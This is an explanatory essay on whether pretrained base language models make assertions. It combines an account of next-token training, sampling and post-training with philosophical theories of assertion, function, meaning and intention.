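# Do Pretrained Base Language Models Assert Anything?

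## What is a base model, and what makes a sentence an assertion?

A base language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how text continues and has had no further training as an assistant. Given the start of a document, such as a recipe or a quiz question, it can write what might come next. Much of its output has the grammatical form of a statement of fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Whether anyone has stated anything when a model produces such a sentence is disputed. Answering the question requires both machine learning, to explain how the sentence was produced, and the philosophy of language, in which philosophers have studied what stating something involves for more than a century.

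### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens roughly match words. In other languages, they tend to be smaller. For example, *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), counts 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model takes the tokens so far, known as the context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ).

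The textbook's running example is the context "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut to four tokens to keep the arithmetic simple. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which here is about 7.49.

| Candidate | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Loss if this token came next |
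|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.51 |

During pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text by lowering the loss shown in the table's last column. Each document already contains the next token at every position, so nobody has to label anything. The loss at a position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next (the table uses natural logarithms). If the document continued with "all", the loss is 0.81; if it continued with "that", the loss is 2.51. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and the process repeats over the whole corpus. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of training text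 at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. A player guesses a passage piece by piece and, after each miss, learns the right answer before going on. Similarly, after each prediction, the training procedure discards the model's guess and supplies the real text before the next prediction. The model therefore never continues its own output during pretraining, and only assigns probabilities to words that somebody else has already written.

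The "right answer" here is the token that comes next in the document, whether or not the document is accurate. Suppose that in pupils' quiz answers, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" nine times in ten and with "Sydney" one time in ten. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher loss, about 0.47, even though Canberra is the capital. In general, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the continuations.

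A model that predicts text can also generate it. A program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. In the example, it would draw "all" 44 times in 100. The context then becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Whoever runs the program can also change the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax step. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. In the limit, as the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the output is the same every time. At ordinary settings, the same model with the same quiz in its context may output "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next, only because the random draw differed.

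### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began as base models and then went through post-training, the training after pretraining that shapes a model's replies. Post-training usually has several stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with good responses. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the response that people or another model preferred. Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

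Base and post-trained models respond differently to the same prompt. Lambert gives the example "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if the prompt had opened a list of office-holders. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, gave a full sentence naming Bush and added the dates of his two terms. Early GPT models could also fail to answer a request. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is a sensible continuation if the document is a list of exercises.

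"Base" describes a model's training history, which a reader cannot reliably identify from its output. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how to get a rudimentary assistant from a base model without further training. A user puts a transcript of a helpful assistant's conversations into the context and adds a new question, and the model predicts the assistant's next turn. The replies can read much like a chatbot's, but the model is still predicting text as it did in pretraining, and the context makes helpful replies the likely continuation.

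Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that the data for this stage often includes text in the format of instructions and answers, so a model released as "base" may already have had a good deal of practice at answering requests. Arcee AI drew attention to the problem by releasing three versions from a single training run. According to *Trinity Large*, "TrueBase" is a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, "Base" is the product of the full 17-trillion-token recipe, and the third is a lightly post-trained chat model. Pairs of base and post-trained models remain common in current open families such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and researchers still treat the two differently. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), for example, the base models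 receive raw text and the post-trained ones receive prompts in a chat format. Models like TrueBase are the cleanest case for a philosopher, because no stage of their training was designed to make them respond to anyone.

### One sentence, five uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. Philosophers since the German logician Gottlob Frege have separated that act from the sentence used to perform it. The sentence's *content* is what it says, which can be true or false. The *force* of an utterance is what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, asking whether it is true, guessing that it is, or pretending that it is. The American philosopher Charles Peirce made the same distinction, noting that a person can affirm a proposition, deny it, doubt it, wish for it or put it as a question without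 changing the proposition itself.

People can say "The capital of Australia is Canberra" without asserting it, even though its content and truth stay the same. A friend who says it in answer to a traveller's question asserts it, and the traveller could fairly reply, "How do you know?" A journalist who reports that a minister opened a speech with those words makes a claim about the speech, not about Australia. A teacher who reads the sentence aloud from a true-or-false worksheet, for a class to judge, doesn't claim that it is true, and neither does an actor who speaks it on stage while playing a diplomat. Nor does someone who reasons aloud, "Suppose the capital of Australia is Canberra; then the parliament is probably there."

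Of these cases, the supposition shows most clearly that a sentence can keep its ordinary meaning without being asserted. Someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella sellers in the street" leaves open whether it is raining. Yet from that conditional and "it is raining", one may infer that there will be umbrella sellers, and the inference works only if "it is raining" has the same content in both places. A change in meaning therefore cannot explain why the supposition is not asserted, though one might try to explain words on a stage or inside quotation marks that way. In a fragment of 1897, which appears in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege remarked that people overlook the difference between "the thought expressed and the assertion of its truth" because the two usually come together in a sentence.

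An utterance can be true without being an assertion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, someone in a windowless room tests a microphone by saying "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. The speaker has said something true but asserted nothing. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) adds the examples of a person who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to practise the pronunciation, and ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the same sentence. Unlike the person, the ants don't intend to produce speech at all.

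Donald Davidson argued that no special word or sign could make whatever follows it an assertion. If such a sign existed, actors and jokers would use it too, because they would need it to imitate someone asserting convincingly. L. Jonathan Cohen had taken an opposing view in 1964, arguing that a sentence like "I promise to read that novel" has its force built into its meaning. The usual objection is that a person who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has used the right words but promised nothing. This objection seems correct, and it means that someone who wants to know whether a sentence is an assertion has to consider who or what produced it and in what setting. Theories of assertion disagree about what to look for there.

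### Five accounts of what asserting is

The oldest account, which goes back at least to Kant, is that to assert something is to express a belief. Since liars assert things they don't believe, later philosophers such as Max Black and Davidson hold only that people who assert something *represent themselves* as believing it. That would explain why "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd even though it could easily be true.

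Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of meaning can easily be turned into an account of assertion. On this account, a speaker asserts something when they intend the hearer to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Leaving a man's handkerchief at a murder scene to make a detective believe the man was the murderer is not an assertion, because the plan works only if the detective does not notice the intention.

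In Robert Stalnaker's account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, the set of propositions that participants in a conversation take for granted for the purposes of that conversation. If the others accept it, they rule out the possibilities in which it is false, and later remarks can presuppose it. Stalnaker acknowledged that conjecturing and assuming change the common ground in the same way, so the account needs something more to pick out only assertion.

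Charles Hamblin and Robert Brandom explain assertion by the obligations it places on the speaker. Someone who asserts something must not blatantly contradict it later, and must either defend it against reasonable challenges or take it back. On Brandom's version, hearers also gain the right to claim whatever follows from the assertion, and can refer challenges back to the original speaker.

Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule, much as the rules of chess define chess. The rule is that one must assert something only if one knows it. An act counts as an assertion because the rule applies to it, so someone who asserts something without knowing it breaks the rule but still makes an assertion. Rival accounts replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest experiments on ordinary speakers' judgements favour justification,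 although the dispute continues.

Other surveys group the views differently. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) has four groups, which take assertions to be sayings with certain norms, effects, causes or commitments. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) lists six views, two of which are not among the five above. On the grammatical view, assertions are distinguished by the declarative sentences people use to make them. The worksheet and the stage seem to be counterexamples, since the sentences there are also declarative. On the no-assertion view, the word "assertion" does not pick out any single interesting kind of act.

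The five accounts mostly agree about easy cases, but for different reasons. On Grice's account, the actor does not assert his line because he does not intend the audience to form a belief about Australia. On the commitment account, the reason is that the audience may not demand evidence from him. The case is harder for the belief account than it first appears, because acting involves representing oneself, in some sense, as believing the line. Defenders of that account need a narrower sense of "represent", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes is not easy to specify.

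The commitment account and Grice's account can give different verdicts when the speaker is unusual. Suppose a suspect under questioning keeps repeating an alibi with no hope that anyone will believe it. Under the commitment account this is plainly an assertion, and the police will hold the suspect to it. Under a literal reading of Grice's first condition it is not, because one can hardly intend to produce a belief that one is sure will not follow. A base model, if it is a speaker at all, is much more unusual than this suspect, so whether it asserts anything may depend on which account one holds.

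### Three questions about the output

Nearly all the philosophical writing on machines and assertion concerns chatbots (post-trained models). Following the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, Williams and Bayne allow that the outputs of a model with only next-token training "might function merely to be statistically probable", whereas suitable fine-tuning may give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. An argument that chatbots assert may therefore fail for base models. Arguments against chatbot assertion will often apply even more strongly to base models, though each one needs checking.

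Whether a base model asserts anything depends on whether anything in how it produces sentences could give them assertoric force.

Whether it *informs* anyone is a second question with, possibly, a different answer. A thermometer informs people about the temperature without claiming anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) presses a version of this point about chatbots. Suppose that for lack of real intentions their output is only "quasi-assertion". It does not follow that people cannot learn from it much as they learn from one another, because the beliefs and intentions behind an ordinary assertion may play no part in how a hearer gets knowledge out of it. An airport announcement about a gate change is useful whether an employee or a computer produced it. (The paper goes on to sketch an independent reason for thinking that the two cases do differ.)

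A lie is usually defined as an assertion of what the speaker believes to be false, so a model that asserts nothing tells no lies, whatever it outputs about Sydney. This does not settle whether a base model can be dishonest, because lying is not the only form of dishonesty. The man who plants the handkerchief asserts nothing, but he intends to deceive the detective.

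## Why would continuing a document commit the model to nothing?

The main argument that a base model asserts nothing starts from what pretraining rewards.

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever comes next in the document.
2. What comes next is true in some documents and false in others.
3. So nothing in pretraining gives the model's output the function of being true.
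4. Nothing can make assertions unless its output has that function.
5. So a base model makes no assertions.

A thermometer has the function, in the sense meant here, of showing the temperature, even if it is stuck at 20 degrees and failing to do so. A random text generator has no such function, so it isn't succeeding at anything when it happens to print "20 degrees" on a mild day. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, call functions of this kind descriptive. They hold that anything capable of assertion must produce outputs with descriptive functions and be open to sanctions from those it deals with, and that pretrained models without fine-tuning don't produce outputs with descriptive functions. They also deny that models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" assert, but the lack of descriptive functions gives them a separate and simpler reason to deny it of base models.

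Several accounts of assertion support step 4. Williams and Bayne list views on which assertions aim at truth, present a proposition as true, or have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. Step 4 allows for lies, because it concerns what a speaker's output is for in general. A liar who tells a tourist that the capital of Australia is Sydney has no interest in the sentence being true, but the tourist believes it because people who name a capital are normally trying to get it right. Someone who thinks that assertion consists only in taking on commitments may still reject step 4. But most of the dispute about base models is over whether step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

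### Three documents, one capital

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" appear in three training documents. The first is an encyclopedia article. The second is a failed geography exam on which the pupil has already named Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil and New York as the capital of the United States. The third is a novel in which a con man is talking to a tourist, just after the narrator has warned that the con man lies about everything. The encyclopedia continues with "Canberra" and the other two with "Sydney".

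The table compares two imaginary models, with invented probabilities. One adjusts its prediction to the document, while the other gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05 in every document.

| Document | Next word | Adjusting model: probability of that word | Loss | Fixed model: probability of that word | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Canberra | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
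| Failed exam | Sydney | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Liar in a novel | Sydney | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 2.01 |

On the exam paper, a model that gives "Sydney" 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and a model that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, so training penalises the true answer there. With a softmax output, each training step pushes up the logit of the word that came next in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes down the logit of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. These amounts depend on the model's probabilities and the word that came next, not on which city is the capital. For the fixed model, the exam paper pushes "Sydney" up and "Canberra" down, each with a strength of 0.95. The encyclopedia pushes the other way with a strength of only 0.05, because the model already predicted that text well.

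Failed exams and lying con men are presumably rare, so the equal weighting in the table exaggerates the fixed model's disadvantage. Suppose instead that of every 100 documents containing the phrase, 98 are like the encyclopedia, one is like the exam and one is like the novel. The adjusting model then has an average loss of about 0.04 and the fixed model about 0.11. The gap is much smaller, but training still favours the adjusting model, which writes "Sydney" on the exam.

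The *prediction orthogonality thesis*, a term used in AI safety writing since 2022, holds more generally that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill up to its own. The name adapts that of an older thesis, that agents with any level of intelligence can have any goal. Improving a predictor therefore doesn't restrict it to predicting wiser or more honest people. A stronger model should be better at continuing both encyclopedias and the papers of failing pupils, so on the exam it would give "Sydney" a higher probability than a weaker model would.

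The thesis is plausible, and it supports step 2. But it concerns only what a predictor *can* simulate, and a system can produce falsehoods and still have the function of producing truths, as is true of people. Step 3 therefore needs further support.

### Facts and the words that follow them

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, draws a distinction that might explain why continuing a document would commit the model to nothing. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he answers "Burundi". She then gets the same answer from a program built on a language model. Bob knows that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could look it up if she doubted him. The model supplies words that are likely to come next. According to Shanahan, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different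 from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

Shanahan also compares three prompts. The right continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" depends on what happened on the Moon. The right continuation of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" depends on what happens in Tolkien's novels, and the right continuation of "Twinkle twinkle" depends only on the wording of a nursery rhyme. People treat these as different kinds of question, but a language model's task is to continue the text each time.

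Shanahan's "bare-bones" model is the network considered apart from the larger program around it, such as a chat application, and is not the same thing as a base model. Shanahan's point covers base models but also applies to fine-tuned networks, so it gives no special reason to treat a base model differently from the network inside a chatbot.

The nursery rhyme shows only that a system can predict words when there is no fact to report. But there is a fact about Burundi, and a model might predict the word by keeping track of that fact. In 2022 Shanahan ruled this out, writing that the mechanisms inside a bare model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the sequences it predicts. The experiments described below suggest that this claim is too strong.

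Two years later, Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejected the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. On this later account, the point is about when a word like "belief" is appropriate. Shanahan is happy to say that a bare model encodes knowledge, but finds it misleading to attribute beliefs to something that does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. This view of the word "belief" is reasonable, but it leaves open whether training has given the model's output the function of being true, which step 3 denies.

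### What training selects for

Assessing step 3 requires an account of where functions come from. According to the selected-effects theory, the dominant account in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is whatever its past instances did that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Learning can establish functions in the same way as natural selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies the theory to language models, whose training keeps the internal states that help lower the loss and changes the rest.

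On this theory, step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because a trait can have a function and fail at it most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention animals for which missing a predator could be fatal. Such an animal is safer if it treats many harmless things as predators. Most of its alarms may be false, but they still have the function of indicating predators, because the few correct ones kept its ancestors alive. So false sentences in a corpus don't by themselves show that a model's output lacks the function of being true.

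The exam paper gives a better reason. A false alarm uses up the animal's energy and does nothing for its survival, so it counts as a failure that natural selection didn't eliminate. When the exam continues with "Sydney", by contrast, a model that predicted "Sydney" has a lower loss, and training strengthens whatever in the weights led to that prediction. The false continuation counts as a success by the same measure as the true one in the encyclopedia. Step 2 should include the claim that training *rewards* falsehood wherever the document contains it, which would make the case for step 3 much stronger.

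There is a second reason to doubt that a base model's sentences have acquired the function of being true. On the selected-effects theory, a thing's function depends on what earlier instances of it did. A base model's sentences have no earlier instances, because in pretraining the model only assigns probabilities to other people's words. When somebody later samples a sentence from those probabilities, any function the sentence has must come from the probabilities, and training kept those because they fit the text.

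Tying functions to history has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. They imagine a model that has had only pretraining but that, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a model that has also had post-training. The two would give the same probabilities for every prompt, but the internal states that acquired a function in the post-trained model through tuning on human preferences would lack that function in the other. A reader who finds this incredible has a reason to reject the selected-effects theory, and would then need another way to decide whether step 3 is true.

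Grindrod raises a related worry in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Grindrod agrees that pretraining alone does not plausibly give a model functions that involve the world, but thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about anything, since fine-tuning isn't what made today's models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs doesn't determine whether its states have functions, since many simple organisms have states with functions.

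Their reply seems right. Suppose a jeweller leaves a clock stopped at ten past ten in a shop window because the hands look good there. If it shows ten past ten at noon, it is wrong only if someone has first wound and set it, which takes a minute and doesn't improve the mechanism.

The clock example also reveals a gap in the argument. A clock gets its function from the people who made and set it, not from selection among clocks, but step 3 covers only pretraining. Some philosophers think the intentions of designers, deployers and users are a better basis than training history for determining what an AI system's states represent. A developer who releases a base model for others to build on need not intend its sentences to be true. But for someone who types the opening of an encyclopedia article to look up a capital, the output is supposed to be right. If that purpose is enough to give the output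 a descriptive function, the same sentence from the same model has that function for this user but not for a novelist who wants dialogue for a con man. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody's purposes give the output a descriptive function when pretraining doesn't, which will be true on some occasions and false on others.

### A corpus that is mostly true

The most serious challenge to step 3 holds even if functions come from selection. Most of what people write about capital cities is true, because the writers, or someone they learned from, had been in contact with the facts. A model that tracks facts about the world may therefore predict text better than one that tracks only words. If so, truth partly explains why the model has the weights it has, and on the selected-effects theory, a system's functions come from causes of this kind.

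Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from its *ultimate* functions, which are the further ends it serves by predicting tokens. These ends could include describing the world accurately. The clearest case is post-training. If preference training favours only the more accurate of two answers, it selects for accuracy itself.

For pretraining, the argument is more indirect. The same state of the world can be described in a huge number of ways. The fact that Canberra is Australia's capital is reflected in phrases such as "Canberra, the Australian capital" and "she flew to Canberra to address the federal parliament". A model could memorise each phrase separately, or it could represent the fact once and use it to predict all of them. Representing the fact once takes far fewer parameters, so training should favour it.

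There is some direct evidence that this happens. Othello-GPT is a transformer (the type of network used in nearly all current language models) that researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They found directions in its internal activations that encode whether each square is empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When they edited those activations so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using its record of the board to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a game is an unusually favourable case, because it has fixed pieces and strict rules. For models of ordinary text, they claim only that pretraining produces world-involving functions "in limited domains".

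In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones in its internal states, which lowered its loss on later tokens. Experiments on pretrained language models supported the same pattern.

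A calculation with invented numbers shows why the separation helps. Suppose 90% of documents are careful, with statements that are true 99% of the time, and the other 10% are careless, with statements that are true 40% of the time. At the start of an unknown document, the best estimate of the probability that the next statement is true is 0.93. After two true statements it rises to 0.98, and after two false ones it drops to 0.40. A model can make this adjustment only if it internally represents which earlier statements were true.

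The con man example supports the same point. Predicting what he will name as the capital of Australia requires ruling out the right answer, so a model that predicts liars well probably needs to represent the truth. This is enough to reject Shanahan's 2022 claim that a bare model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. It doesn't yet show that the *output* has the function of being true, because the same sensitivity also lowers the loss when the text contains lies and mistakes.

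An experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) helps separate the effect of a claim being true from the effect of it being common. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct and incorrect solutions equal probability.

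When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution and the rest to all the possible wrong ones combined. The smaller models did not favor the correct solution. Krestnikov also tested errors that came from one false rule, applied to every problem of a given type. With these errors, none of the models favored the correct solution, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 48.8%. In a further test on models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it when the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern that the model could learn.

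The same 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the particular wrong one in the corpus in 87.4% of pairs. This much stronger figure is misleading because wrong answers can take many forms. A model that gives half its probability to the right answer and spreads the other half over ten wrong ones will give the right answer the higher probability in every such comparison, even though it is just as likely to produce a wrong answer as the right one.

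Krestnikov's results suggest that these models resist irregular error, and that truth benefits when it is more regular than the error. This explanation is incomplete, because the models also preferred the truth to one false rule of a different construction, by 55.6% to 44.4% at 86 million parameters, and two experiments designed to find the mechanism did not find it. The training objective also did not reward the 59% preference for truth, since an even split between the two solutions in the corpus would have given the lowest loss. These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, and in ordinary text truth has the advantage of being common as well as regular. But the results count against the idea that learning to predict favours truth as such.

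### True when the document is

Even if pretraining gives some of a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, its output may not have that function. Othello-GPT's activations may well have the function of representing the board, but its output is a move, not a description of the board. In the con man example, the model's internal state registers that the capital is Canberra, but its output is "Sydney". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such internal states can make a model's output meaningful without anyone having to interpret it, but they expressly leave aside whether models perform linguistic acts. In the terms used earlier, their argument may secure the content of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but it doesn't settle the force.

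A defender of the objection could still argue that what a base model's output is supposed to do depends on the document. A flounder's skin has the function of matching the seabed, so it is supposed to be pale on pale sand but not everywhere. Perhaps a base model's output is likewise supposed to be true when the document is an encyclopedia but not when it is a failed exam. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a few worked examples in the context can lead a pretrained model to take on the standard of the task they illustrate. For example, the task might be to match colour words with numerical colour values, where whether an answer is right depends on the colour. But a list of countries paired with the wrong capitals sets a task just as well, so any standard of truth acquired in this way comes from the prompt.

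This weaker claim is the most that the objection can establish, and even that may be too much. For about thirty years before 1956, biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. If the context is clearly a page from a 1940 textbook, a good predictor continues "Human cells contain" with "48", and training on that page rewards it for doing so. This case differs from the exam and the novel because the textbook's author was sincere and careful. The author was trying to state the truth and failed by writing "48", whereas the model succeeds by producing it. So even in honest documents, the output's function seems to be to match what documents of that kind contain, and the output is true to the extent that they are.

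A court interpreter is in a similar position. Most of what witnesses say may be true, and knowing the facts helps an interpreter do the job well. For example, an interpreter who knows the city can more easily make out a muffled street name. But the job is still to render what the witness said, and an interpreter who accurately renders a false statement has done it properly. An interpreter can say "The capital of Australia is Canberra" for one witness and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" for the next, without contradicting anything or having anything to take back. A base model given the encyclopedia and then the exam can do the same.

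## Could a base model assert under any leading theory of assertion?

The argument from pretraining assumes that nothing can assert unless its output has the function of being true. A person can reject that assumption and still hold one of the main theories of assertion, so a base model might assert by some other standard. But all the theories assume that an asserted sentence means something, and some philosophers deny that the output of language models does.

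### Does the output mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking she has seen the flying animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though another interpretation was more natural for her hearers. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to many possible languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, so something about the speaker must settle which conventions apply.

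Sita has such an intention if a thought about flying mammals explains why she said "bat", even if she didn't consciously plan it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have nothing equivalent, and their reasons apply to base models too. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it acquires would be about which tokens go together, and any intention would be to predict the next one. They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. They think people who read a model's output pretend that a competent speaker produced it, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to form a sentence. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

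*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects the claim that meaning requires such intentions. In one example, a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but slips and says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant didn't intend to say "rats" but still loses the point because the sentence is false, and it couldn't be false if it were meaningless. Similarly, if a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake, the nurse has received a meaningful sentence and could reasonably act on it. The paper concludes that a word has its conventional meaning if the process that produced it selected that word and a chain of earlier uses connects it to the occasion when somebody coined it.

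The paper argues that a model can select a word, as opposed to a string of letters, and uses "racket" as its example. During pretraining, the loss pushes the model's internal representations of some occurrences of "racket" in one direction, to predict nearby words like "tennis" and "serve", and pushes others in another direction, to predict words like "din" and "banging". This also answers the point about the single vector for "bat". A transformer starts from the same vector each time, but its later layers change that vector according to the surrounding words. The separation comes from pretraining, so base models have it too.

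The examples of Sita's bat and the contestant's rats are compatible. A speaker's intention may determine which of a word's existing meanings applies without giving the word those meanings. On this view, a base model's sentence about a bat might have no definite meaning if nothing in the context favours either kind of bat. But a sentence about Canberra in an encyclopedia article has little ambiguity for an intention to resolve.

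Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on the same strings of text in that community would have the same weights and give the same output, so meaning makes no difference to it. This seems right, but meaning makes no difference to a photocopier either, and they accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Carson wrote. So a system's insensitivity to meaning can't be enough to make its output meaningless. A base model doesn't simply copy, but it does reuse words in patterns that come from their established uses.

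So "The capital of Australia is Canberra" probably has its ordinary content when a base model produces it. But *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* itself warns against inferring from this that the system has asserted that content. The quiz contestant produced a meaningful sentence about rats, but it is doubtful that the contestant was claiming anything about them.

### Expressing a belief

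Even if a base model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, on the belief account it asserts this only if its output expresses the belief. When the document is a failed exam, the model outputs "Sydney", which doesn't express the belief. In an encyclopedia article, the belief does help to produce "Canberra", but a belief can help to produce a sentence that doesn't express it. For example, an actor improvising the part of a competent geography teacher uses what he believes about Australia's capital to get the answer right. If the teacher were incompetent, he would use the same belief to get it wrong. Either way, the belief only helps him work out what the character would say. A base model's belief would likewise only help it predict how the document is likely to continue.

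Random sampling further loosens the connection between belief and output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model with Sita giving someone directions to New York University. All the wordings she can choose from express the same belief about which train to take. The tokens that a program samples from don't all express one belief, so the same model with the same belief may produce "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next. Setting the temperature to zero would remove this difficulty, but the model would still be in the actor's position.

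A base model also fails to assert on the version of the belief account that only requires representing *oneself* as believing what one says. When a base model continues a memoir with "I grew up in Canberra, the capital", the word "I" refers to the simulated author, the writer or character whose words the model is predicting. The sentence represents that person as believing that Canberra is the capital. Similarly, a first-person novel represents its narrator as believing things, and readers don't attribute those beliefs to the novelist. The model therefore doesn't represent itself as believing that Canberra is the capital, even if it has that belief.

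### Intending someone to believe it

Grice's account requires a speaker to intend that a hearer believe something and recognise that intention. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues that no standard language model can have such intentions. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and use them to explain behaviour. According to Tiehen, this ability consists in understanding what mental states cause and what causes them. A system that doesn't understand causes would have no concept of belief or intention, so it couldn't intend anyone to form a belief or recognise an intention.

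Tiehen's case that language models don't understand causes relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that nothing can learn causal relations from statistics alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain for 1600 to 1836 show that the chance of rain on any day was 71% higher when the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. Prayer may bring rain, or droughts may lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, as the economists who studied the records believe. The correlation fits both explanations. To choose between them, a learner has to start with some causal assumptions, and on Pearl's view standard deep learning models start with none.

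The argument has the advantage of denying models only intentions about minds, which leaves open whether they have other intentions. Its weak point is the comparison between a training corpus and the church records. A corpus can include the economists' explanation of the records, as well as reports of what happened when an experimenter changed one thing. A model that learns from such text gets its causal information from people who already had causal assumptions. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial.

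Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. Winnie Street and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about sixth-order mental states, compared with 82% for people. (These questions involve six nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, and so on.) Tiehen suggests that models learn how *words* such as "belief" and "desire" are related, but not how the mental states themselves are related. This is possible, but it becomes less plausible as models succeed in more varied situations.

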